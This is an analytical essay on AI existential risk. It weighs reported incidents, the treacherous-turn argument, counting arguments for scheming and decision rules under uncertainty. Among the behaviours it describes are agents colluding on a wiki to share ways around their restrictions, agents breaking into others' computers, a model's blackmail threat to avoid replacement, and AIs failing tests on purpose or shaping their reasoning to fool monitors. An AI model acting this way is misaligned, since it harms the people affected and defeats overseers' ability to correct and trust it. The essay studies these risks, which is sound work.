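In a June incident, researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472* that the agents were supposed to look things up on the internet without writing anything there. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

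These cases are better evidence of indifference than the chess games because the organizations and websites were real. The agents appear to have treated other people's computers as a means to finish a task, much as Bostrom would predict. An agent with nothing against its victims could plant malware under a false name as a step towards an assigned goal, even though doing so looks hostile.

The disclosures list failures but omit the total number of agents tested, which is a serious gap. Three agents out of a hundred breaking out of a test is a very different finding from three out of ten million. Clark suspects such incidents will become more common as agents become more capable, which seems likely, but a list of cases can't establish a rate.

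### Cooperation with whom

The agents on the wiki cooperated very well with one another, against the wishes of the people who had set the task. AIs that cooperate with one another therefore won't necessarily cooperate with people. This weakens the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check, at least when they all have the same task and gain by sharing.

Researchers often use simple games to study cooperation, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a model and a person play ten rounds of a game in which each can share or grab. If both share, they get 3 points each. If both grab, they get 1 each. If only one grabs, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The person shares until the model grabs, then grabs in every later round.

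A model that always shares ends up with 30 points, while one that grabs from the start gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Even a completely selfish model does best by sharing nine times and grabbing only in the last round, which gives it 32 points. To test whether the model cares about the other player, an experimenter should look at the last round, when the person can no longer retaliate.

Even in that round, a language model's choice is ambiguous. It may grab because game theory textbooks recommend it, or share because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The points are also useless to the model, so it gives up little by being generous. A better test would give the model a real task that it could finish faster by harming someone. Roughly this situation arose by accident in the summer of 2026.

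Training experiments are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. The share of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, so good conduct in one area can spread to others just as bad conduct can. But the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. The advice may have suppressed the malicious answers without undoing everything that caused them.

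### One act with several explanations

In most of these cases, such as the blackmail, the same act could come from role-play, a training error or a stable goal. If testers changed the scenario, they would expect different behavior under each explanation.

| Why the model makes the threat | What testers should see in other scenarios |
|---|---|
| Role-play: it is continuing what looks like a thriller | Fewer threats when the emails look less like a plot |
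| Training error: some of its examples rewarded threats or manipulation | Similar misconduct in similar situations, which corrected examples can remove |
| Stable goal: it is trying to stay in operation | Resistance to replacement by whatever method works best, including quiet ones |

Role-play and training error explain the emergent misalignment results better than a stable goal does. The malicious answers depended on how closely a prompt resembled the training examples, changed with the format of those examples, and mostly disappeared after training on 120 good examples. A stable goal of harming people would presumably persist whether the model had learned from advice in prose or in code.

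An AI system can do harm while role-playing. If an agent with access to a company's email sends an engineer a blackmail threat because villains do that in stories, the engineer has still been threatened. The cause matters mainly for deciding what to do next. A training error calls for better data, and role-play calls for giving the system a better-defined character. A stable goal would be much more worrying, because the system might hide it from anyone who tried to remove it.

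The labels "hostile", "indifferent" and "cooperative" also suggest that each system has one attitude, but a fine-tuned model can give malicious answers a fifth of the time and helpful ones the rest. The labels are more accurate when they describe what a system does in a given type of situation. Tests can support predictions about similar situations, but they are a weaker guide to unfamiliar ones.

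### Good behaviour while weak

The most important unfamiliar situation is one in which people can no longer stop the system. Bostrom warns that an unfriendly AI might behave well during testing so that its makers release it. It would reveal its real goals only once it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual", a change he calls the treacherous turn. The AI might also fail hard tests on purpose to seem weaker than it is, or let its programmers destroy it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

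The legal scholar Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reasoning to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose. They say that when a deer dies unseen in a forest fire, its suffering seems pointless, so it probably is. Sceptical theists reject this inference because they think humans know too little about possible goods to tell whether suffering is really pointless. In their view, God may have reasons that people cannot grasp.

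Bostrom similarly argues that an AI seeming friendly doesn't show that it probably is. Danaher argues that in both cases believers appeal to the limits of human understanding to protect a belief about a very powerful being from contrary evidence.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to absurd conclusions. If terrible suffering may serve a greater good that nobody can see, then someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree seems to have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could have an equally absurd result. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson or Google's self-driving car may already be superintelligent and waiting to act. He compares this to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is right in a sense but which people sensibly ignore when making plans.

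Danaher also sees that the argument can support the opposite conclusion. If Bostrom is right, people should be even more worried than he is, and should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has deceived them. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions, but he says that one difference between God and AI favours the more worried one. God is supposed to have created everything, so everything people observe is some evidence about his intentions, while a test shows people a much smaller sample of an AI's behaviour.

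### How much good conduct should count

A new employee who knows that the boss is watching for the first month is a better comparison than Hume's sunrise, because an employee, unlike the sun, can have a reason to behave well before a betrayal. The boss learns something from a month of good work, but would be foolish to conclude that the employee will be just as honest when left alone with the company's money.

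Probability theory gives a more exact answer to Danaher. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that a system is only waiting for its moment. A trustworthy system passes every test, and a treacherous one has some chance of slipping up in each, independently of the others. After 50 tests without a slip, the probability that the system is treacherous is:

0.3 × (1 − s)^50 / (0.3 × (1 − s)^50 + 0.7)

Here s is the chance that a treacherous system slips up in any one test.

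| Chance of a slip per test | Probability of treachery after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 0 | 30% |

If a slip would be evidence of treachery, the absence of slips is evidence against it. The exception is the bottom row of the table, where a treacherous system never slips and good conduct is therefore not evidence either way. So Danaher's complaint is fair against anyone who treats Claude's blackmail as a bad sign but gives no weight to good conduct by a similar model. It applies less to Bostrom, who was writing about an AI intelligent enough to belong near the bottom.

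Current models seem to belong nearer the top, since several have openly misbehaved in tests. Their good conduct is therefore some evidence, but weaker than the formula suggests, because real tests are not independent. A model that can recognize one staged email scenario can probably recognize 50, so passing all 50 may be little better evidence than passing one. Anthropic has already used its tools to find signs that Claude recognized some tests without mentioning it.

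Other kinds of evidence could also support or weaken the belief in a treacherous turn. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment when an AI has first thought of deceiving people and has not yet hidden the thought. In practice, models have spent at least a year deceiving people clumsily enough to get caught. If systems became much more capable without ever making such clumsy attempts, that would be evidence against his view.

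Researchers can also look inside a model. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. They admit that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what kind of misconduct to look for. But Bostrom argues that a smart enough AI would suspect that people were monitoring its thoughts and adjust them. Developers could make this more likely by training models against their own monitors, as Google accidentally did with written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models are already better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

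Even completely honest tests of today's models could not fully show how later systems will behave, because developers will train those systems differently. Wang and colleagues warn that as models become better than people at more tasks, people will miss more of the models' mistakes and tricks, and so will reward some of them. A model that learns to cheat this way may then become deceptive in other areas, as the one that cheated on coding tasks did.

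A later system may also have opportunities that no earlier one had. Good behavior by a model that could not have seized power is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave if it could. Testers can't safely give a system real power to see what it does, so they have to simulate the opportunity, and a system capable of using that power might well be able to detect the simulation.

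## Turning ignorance into a probability

Someone might give no weight to any of the evidence from tests because they think every system so far has been too weak to show what a powerful one would do. They might then accept the strong form of step 3, that nothing favours hostility, indifference or cooperation over the others. But it isn't obvious how likely a disaster would be on that view. People who start from ignorance have reached probabilities from almost zero to almost one.

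### Equal chances for unknown cases

The usual way to turn ignorance into a probability is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and, as Norton notes in *Problems for Probability*, immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face comes up equally often. It works much less well for a machine's attitude to people, because the resulting probability depends on how we list the possibilities.

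| How we list the possibilities | Probability of a dangerous attitude |
|---|---|
| Hostile, indifferent, cooperative | 2/3 |
| Harmful, harmless | 1/2 |
| Hostile, indifferent, benevolent but mistaken, cooperative | 3/4 |
| Hostile, indifferent, cooperative out of care, cooperative out of self-interest | 1/2 |
| Every goal that anyone could describe | Nearly 1 |

The probability in the bottom row is so high because most describable goals, such as calculating digits of pi, have nothing to do with people, and a machine with such a goal would be indifferent to us. The probability changes from row to row even though we have learned nothing about AI.

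These are also not yet probabilities of disaster, because an indifferent machine has to be powerful to do irreversible harm. If it had an even chance of becoming that powerful, the 2/3 in the top row would fall to 1/3. We can't infer that chance from our ignorance about the machine's attitudes.

Keynes made the same point with a book whose cover we haven't seen. If the probability of red is 1/2 because we have no more reason to expect red than not-red, then the same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. The three add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

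A natural solution is to use the most detailed list of cases. If we toss two fair coins, "no heads, one head, two heads" is a bad list because one head can come up in two ways. The more detailed list has four cases, each with a probability of 1/4. Norton replies that this is right only because we know how people toss coins. If the two coins were in a collector's display case, one head and one tail would be the most likely arrangement, since the collector probably wants to show both sides.

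Often there is no most detailed list. We can divide colours as finely as we like, by wavelength or by frequency. Light from 400 to 500 nanometres and light from 600 to 700 nanometres cover equal ranges of wavelength, so they should be equally likely. But measured by frequency, the first range is 150 terahertz wide and the second is 70, so the first should be more than twice as likely. Goals have the same problem. We can divide "make paperclips" into a separate goal for each length of paperclip, then divide each of those by type of wire.

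### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this problem in the 1880s. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. He then asked how likely a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

A chord whose midpoint is a distance d from the centre has a length of 2√(1 − d²). The sides of the triangle have a length of √3, so a chord is longer than a side if d is less than 1/2. There are at least three ways to pick one at random:

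- **Pick two points on the circle.** Turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- **Pick a point on a radius.** Draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
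- **Pick a midpoint anywhere inside the circle.** The chord is longer if the midpoint is inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all the possibilities alike, but they give different answers. Bertrand thought that none of these was wrong and that the question was badly posed.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by imagining someone tossing straws onto the circle from a distance. Moving the circle slightly shouldn't change the chances, and only the answer 1/2 satisfies this condition. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, because Bertrand's question doesn't mention straws. If someone instead stuck two pins into the rim at random and stretched a thread between them, the thread would be longer than a side of the triangle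 a third of the time. In each case, the definite answer comes from knowing how the chord is picked.

### Counting arguments for doom

Many arguments for doom rely on something like the bottom row of the table. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that criticizes them, describes the usual version, in which a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals and people would survive under only a tiny fraction of them. So unless we have good reason to think that training strongly favours friendly goals, the machine will probably have a goal that kills us.

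The researcher Joe Carlsmith made a more specific argument about schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well only as a means to that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

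Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose developers train a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the network could answer the other 99,999,008 in any way. Nearly all of those ways are wrong, so by a counting argument, the network should memorize its 992 answers and fail at the rest. In practice, networks trained like this also do well on problems they haven't seen.

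Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately created networks that fail in this way, by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and they were often only a small adjustment away from good ones. Ordinary training avoids them, so it can't be choosing at random among all the networks that fit the data.

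Defenders of counting arguments replied that the possible rules a network could learn should be weighted, because simpler rules correspond to more settings of the network's parameters and training is therefore more likely to find them. This explains why networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is much simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers. But the goal developers want a network to have might not be simpler than the alternatives.

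Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits to describe, there are 1,000 unintended goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. If each unintended goal takes 20 bits, the intended one has a probability of about 51%. If each takes 15 bits, the probability falls to about 3%. The result depends heavily on the description lengths, which depend on the language we use to describe goals. Nobody knows which language, if any, matches the way networks learn.

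An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, gives some support to both sides. They trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else, as people who worry about unintended goals would expect. However, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. If training drew a goal at random from the astronomical number that fit the examples, such a small change would not have been enough.

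Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that training inserts a goal into a network as a separate part. They think a network learns many habits for different situations, and that "goal" is just our summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, we should ask which behaviour the training data encourages rather than count the possible goals. This view fits the uneven behaviour of current models quite well, but it may fit future systems less well if developers train them to pursue one objective for weeks at a time.

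Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This is far too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, and people who reject the principle of indifference can't use ignorance to get a low number either. They do offer some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. But Claude models already seem to notice subtle signs that they are being tested.

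### Whether the choice of method matters

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses Bertrand's chord paradox to criticize the whole approach. "Most goals are unfriendly" is true under some ways of describing goals, just as Greenland is nearly as large as Africa on some maps. Unless we know how training picks a goal, we can't say which description gives the right proportions. The post still maintains that counting arguments provide a little evidence and should make us uncertain about what AIs will want.

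In the discussion below the post, one reader replied that the choice of method hardly matters here. Bertrand's methods give different answers, but almost any neutral way of dividing up possible minds gives friendly ones a tiny share. Some of the possible settings of the numbers in a gigantic network would produce a superintelligence, but very few of those would produce one that cares about people. To make friendliness common, we would have to build a preference for it into the method.

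The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because saying "almost any" way of dividing the space assumes that we can count the ways. Shackel's work supports this objection. If we try to settle Bertrand's problem by averaging his three answers, we get 13/36, or about 36.1%. But two of the methods pick the chord's midpoint and the other picks its ends. If we give the midpoint and endpoint approaches equal weight, the average is 17/48, or about 35.4%. Shackel argues that the original paradox returns whenever we try to be indifferent between methods.

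If all the sensible methods agree, we don't need to average them. This is a good answer to the abstract objection, and it suggests that a mind drawn at random is very unlikely to be friendly. But it doesn't justify astronomically small probabilities. If we give even 1% of our confidence to a method on which half of all minds are friendly, the overall probability of friendliness is at least 0.5%.

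A more important reply is that training doesn't pick at random from the possible AI systems. The post compares training to evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet legs are common among such animals because evolution favoured them. Similarly, Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to creationists' calculations that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. The creationists' counts may be correct, but natural selection doesn't search at random.

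This comparison doesn't show that AI will be friendly. Legs evolved because they helped animals survive, but developers can reward an AI only for behavior that looks friendly to them. The post's author admits that nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces machines that don't kill us.

Specific evidence can overcome almost any starting probability, however small. The chance that ten random digits are your friend's phone number is one in ten billion, but if your friend writes down ten digits for you, you can be nearly certain that they are. The reader who defended counting arguments accepted this. He illustrated his view with made-up figures, in which a random superintelligent network had an absurdly small chance of being friendly, training on human text raised the chance to about 20%, and later training raised it to perhaps 50%. On these figures, nearly all the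 disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about what training does.

### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

Ignorance can also make people feel safe. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as people had little idea what would follow from the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and described existential risk from AI as a distant possibility like all the others. He also suspected that thinking about the future for a long time makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to picture than how a complicated society will hold together.

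Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would find that reassuring.

Looking for a better version of Cowen's argument, Alexander considered whether disaster is unlikely because it is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, or the ship might be empty. If we list a hundred possibilities and only one is "the aliens kill everyone", that one seems to have a probability of 1%. But someone could just as easily list a hundred ways for the aliens to kill everyone and only one way for them to be friendly. This is the same problem as in the bottom row of the table, except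 that here the long list is used to argue that we are safe.

Alexander gives two base rates, or frequencies in similar past cases, that suggest very different risks from AI. By his count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded an older one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. He says the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

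Neither figure is as good as it looks. People could never have recorded an invention that killed everyone, so the record of inventions would contain no such case even if they had been quite dangerous. And some of the older human species may have evolved into the newer ones, which is different from being killed by them. A small number of cases also can't justify a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this situation:

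estimated probability = (times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

This gives about 1% for inventions and 93% for successor species. Laplace's rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely to begin with, so it relies on the principle of indifference. It also can't determine whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species. To decide that, we would need to know whether AI will act on goals of its own, which depends on what training produces.

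Alexander's criticism is a little unfair to Cowen, who didn't claim that ignorance alone makes AI safe. Cowen also argued that the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that a pause might let China take the lead. He supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. But his arguments are mostly predictions, as is his view that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the effects of radical technologies, he has little basis for making them.

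Alexander says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich", and "AI changes very little" can't all have a probability of 50%, because at most one of them can be true. Alexander could fairly reply that we aren't totally uncertain once we know that the three exclude one another, but then the probability of "AI kills everyone" depends on how many alternatives we list beside it.

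His own estimate for AI was 33%, which he reached by thinking about the question rather than by applying this rule. The rule is more useful for demanding that anyone with a very low or very high estimate explain where it came from.

### Ranges of probability

Perhaps we shouldn't turn ignorance into a single probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that "my probability of doom is 15%" is a different kind of claim from a probability that a bridge will collapse. AI doom is unprecedented, but unprecedented events can sometimes be predicted. If a moon-sized meteor were heading for a planet that nothing had ever hit, its inhabitants could use physics to predict the result. With AI, people disagree about which mechanisms are at work. Two theories might both fit everything observed so far while one predicts catastrophe and the other safety, and we couldn't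 use those observations to choose between them.

Deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in which no single probability seems justified. It is usually represented by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. If the most optimistic member thinks the risk is 5% and the most pessimistic thinks it is 50%, the committee's view is the range from 5% to 50%.

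An example by Daniel Ellsberg shows that a single probability can hide the difference between knowing the odds and guessing them. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The choices make sense if people dislike unknown odds. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The principle of indifference would assign 1/3 to blue as well.

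Norton thinks complete ignorance can't be represented by a probability. He holds that if we know nothing, then "hostile", "indifferent" and "hostile or indifferent" all have the same support, whereas a normal probability would increase as we added cases. Many people will find this hard to accept, since a machine can't be hostile without being hostile or indifferent. Representing ignorance with a set of probability functions avoids the problem, because every function in the set makes the broader claim at least as likely as the narrower one.

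Evidence can narrow a range. Suppose the committee's estimates that a system is treacherous run from 5% to 50%, and the system then passes 50 independent tests. If a treacherous system would have a 5% chance of slipping up on each test, the range becomes roughly 0.4% to 7%. But if a member whose estimate is 50% thinks a treacherous system would never slip up, the top of the range stays at 50%. And if the committee's estimates start out covering every probability from 0 to 1, they still do after the tests, because however strong the evidence is, some members were close enough to certain beforehand that it barely moves them. Someone completely ignorant in this sense could never learn anything from tests like these.

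### Whether bets reveal a number

Critics of ranges argue that our choices reveal the probabilities we assign. The reader who defended counting arguments proposed a bet that pays you a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs you one cent if it does. You imagine that you live in a separate world, so you would survive either way. He said that it would be absurd to refuse, and that if you accept, you must have a probability in mind.

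However, accepting this bet shows only that you think the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion, which even an extreme pessimist would accept. To find an exact probability, we would need to offer you many bets and see where you stop accepting them. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 yellow ones. A reasonable person would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next marble is yellow. If you didn't know what was in the urn, you might buy the ticket for at most 20 cents, sell it for at least 80 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

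If someone forced you to choose at 50 cents, your choice might not reveal a belief. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests looking at what happens when one option gets slightly better. An extra cent on one of two bets should make you prefer it if you think they are exactly equal, but it probably won't if you are undecided because you don't know the odds.

The philosopher Adam Elga has a better objection. Suppose your probability for some claim is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet in which you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. At 80% you would expect to lose $5, so you may refuse. Then they offer the opposite bet, in which you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. At 10% you would expect to lose $7.50, so you may refuse that too. But if you had taken both bets, you would have made $5 whether or not the claim was true.

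In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler disputes Elga's conclusion that rational people must have exact probabilities. A person who knows that both bets are coming can judge them as a pair, which is worth $5 on every probability in the range. The range alone doesn't stop them from refusing the second bet after refusing the first, so Elga has found a real cost. That cost is a reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't show which exact probability to have. A person who chose one arbitrarily to avoid losing $5 would know no more about AI than before.

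If step 3 were true in its strong form, the probability that a machine would be dangerous to us could therefore be almost anything from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts that range can't call the danger remote, as Cowen does, or expect doom because unfriendly goals are more numerous. They can say only that nobody has ruled out a disaster. Narrowing the range requires evidence about how machines get their goals, and people who have such evidence no longer believe that nothing favours one attitude over another.

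## Whether an unknown danger justifies acting

According to step 5, the fact that nobody has ruled out a disaster is reason enough to treat AI as an existential issue. That could mean studying the danger or refusing to build advanced AI at all. Refusing would mean giving up much more, so it needs a stronger justification.

### A decision in made-up units

Suppose people have to decide whether to build a powerful AI without knowing how it will treat them. They gain 10 units if all goes well and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Not building it leaves things as they are, which counts as 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then:

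expected value of building = 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p

The two options break even when p is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. If people knew p, they could decide by comparing it with this figure.

Under deep uncertainty, people have only a range of probabilities. If the reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, the expected value of building runs from about +9 to −293, so people should build if the lowest estimate is right but not if the highest is. Averaging the two gives about 15%, which clearly favors not building, but it treats both estimates as equally credible and so relies on the principle of indifference again.

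Two other rules need no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. They could lose 1,000 by building and would lose nothing by not building, so they don't build. Under the regret rule, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better they could have done with hindsight. If they build and a catastrophe follows, their regret is 1,000. If they don't build and the AI would have been safe, their regret is only 10, so again they don't build.

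These rules suit step 5 because they need only the possibility of a catastrophe. This is also their flaw, since they would lead to the same decision if p were one in a trillion. Anyone who followed the worst-case rule in daily life would never cross a road to buy a newspaper, because they might be killed on the way.

A more moderate rule picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Here the lowest value is −293 for building and 0 for not building, so people who follow the rule don't build. If the range stopped at 0.9%, the lowest value for building would be about +0.9 and they would build. People who follow this rule can therefore disregard tiny risks, but only if they have enough evidence to keep the top of the range low. A completely ignorant person's range goes up to 100%, which makes the rule the same as the worst-case rule for them.

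### The cost of not building

Not building might leave people worse off than they are now, perhaps because they had been counting on AI to support an ageing population. If they lost 40 units this way, building would have the higher expected value for any p below about 5%. The other two rules would still be against building, because its worst result is −1,000, compared with −40 for not building, and its maximum regret is 960, compared with 50.

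The answers change more if AI could prevent another disaster. Suppose a pandemic might also cause a loss of 1,000, and a safe AI would stop it.

| What the future holds | Build | Don't build |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, no pandemic | 10 | 0 |
| Safe AI, pandemic | 10 | −1,000 |
| Catastrophic AI, no pandemic | −1,000 | 0 |
| Catastrophic AI, pandemic | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst result is now −1,000 for both options, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The maximum regret is 1,000 for building (third row) and 1,010 for not building (second row), so under the regret rule people should now build. Both results hold regardless of how likely the pandemic is. If a defender of step 5 relies on the regret rule, anyone who thinks of a disaster that AI might prevent could use the same rule to argue for building.

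Comparing expected values works better in this case. If the pandemic has a 2% chance of happening, whatever the AI is like, not building has an expected value of −20 and the break-even point for p rises to about 3%. But this requires estimates of both probabilities.

Rivalry can also lead countries to build a dangerous AI. Suppose a country values a catastrophe that kills everyone at −1,000 and having its own AI without a catastrophe at 10. It expects its rival to build the AI anyway, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Staying out then has an expected value of −50. Building has an expected value of −40.5 if it adds no further risk, so the country builds, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. But if joining the race made people careless and raised the risk to 10%, building would have an expected value of −91, and staying out would be better.

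In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to leave less time for safety research, take money and people away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together. They also doubt that China would build superintelligence even if the United States did not, since China does not yet appear to be racing towards it.

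### Who has to prove what

One way to defend step 5 is to shift the burden of proof to those who call AI safe, so that nobody has to show it is dangerous. Armstrong (2015), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, argued that people should take the risk seriously unless they have clear evidence that AI poses no threat.

Armstrong's main reason was the record of AI predictions. The scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, expected great progress in a single summer. They were wrong, even though they were leading experts who had programmed computers. Armstrong concluded that people should be uncertain about AI, and that it would be absurd to put the probability that AI is dangerous above 90% or below 10%.

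The 10% figure does not follow from failed predictions about when AI would arrive. Those failures are a reason to distrust confident people on both sides, but we can't infer from them how likely a machine is to be dangerous. Armstrong has a better argument for a much lower threshold. Even a 0.001% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 70,000 deaths in a population of seven billion. (His article mistakenly gives 700,000.) To dismiss the risk, someone would have to show that it is even lower, and Armstrong reports that people who claim only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong are wrong about 15% of the time.

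Suppose someone argues that the risk is only 0.001%. If there is a 15% chance that the argument is mistaken, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about 0.15%, or 150 times the original estimate. Anyone who calls the risk negligible therefore needs evidence that the argument is sound.

In the made-up example, a 0.15% probability of catastrophe would not justify refusing to build, but it could justify safety research. Suppose the research uses up half a unit and halves the probability of catastrophe. It is then worth doing if p is above about 0.1%, roughly a tenth of the level at which people should refuse to build without the research. Armstrong asks only that people work seriously on the risk, so his conclusion needs far less support than a ban would.

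A stricter version of the burden of proof would forbid building anything until someone proves it safe. Drug companies must meet a somewhat similar standard, but they can first test a new drug on a few volunteers. There is no equally safe way to test what an AI would do with power over humanity. If the required proof is impossible to obtain, demanding it amounts to a permanent ban, and those who demand it should argue for the ban openly.

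The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks even a delay would be a mistake. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he separates two claims. The first is that AI progress is likely to produce a superintelligence that aims to wipe people out. The second is that if a superintelligence had that aim, people could do little about it. He thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second, which gives no reason for delay without the first.

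This distinction is useful, but Agar asks for too much. A machine could kill people to get their electricity without having their extinction as a goal. A delay can also be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely, because in the example people should refuse to build at a 2% risk.

Agar also thinks people can reasonably expect to learn how to control AI. He compares the problem to making a longer-lasting battery for electric cars, which engineers expected to do before they knew exactly how. He contrasts it with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, which no trend in technology brings any closer. He argues that the solution will come from progress in AI, so slowing that progress would delay it. He expects machines to become only gradually capable of acting in the world, which would give people time to make them friendly.

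Events have partly supported him. Researchers needed language models to study before they could develop tools for reading the models' activations, and agents have improved by degrees. But some of those agents have already broken into other people's computers, and the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Progress in AI can therefore produce the solution too late. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them, which widens if the systems' abilities grow faster than that capacity. They admit that there is no agreed scale for either, so it is hard to tell how wide the gap is now.

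People can also keep their options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper by the US research organization RAND that recommends this because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Its recommendations for the United States include investing in safety research, developing ways to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans.

In the example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, and a test would reveal which. Building immediately has an expected value of about −142, and never building has a value of 0. Testing first and building only if the risk is 0.1% has an expected value of about 4.5, before subtracting the cost of the test. Keeping options open would be worth much less if a dangerous AI could pass the test, or if people could no longer stop by the time they knew the result.

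### Dangers that nobody can conceive of

The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic objection. He asks how people can "constructively define something" that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, take him to be giving a reason to discount the threat. They reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real risk.

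This reply works against anyone who concludes that superintelligence is improbable because they cannot imagine it, but it does not show that the danger is probable. People can cite viruses as an example only because viruses turned out to be real, and nobody can list the inconceivable dangers that never appeared.

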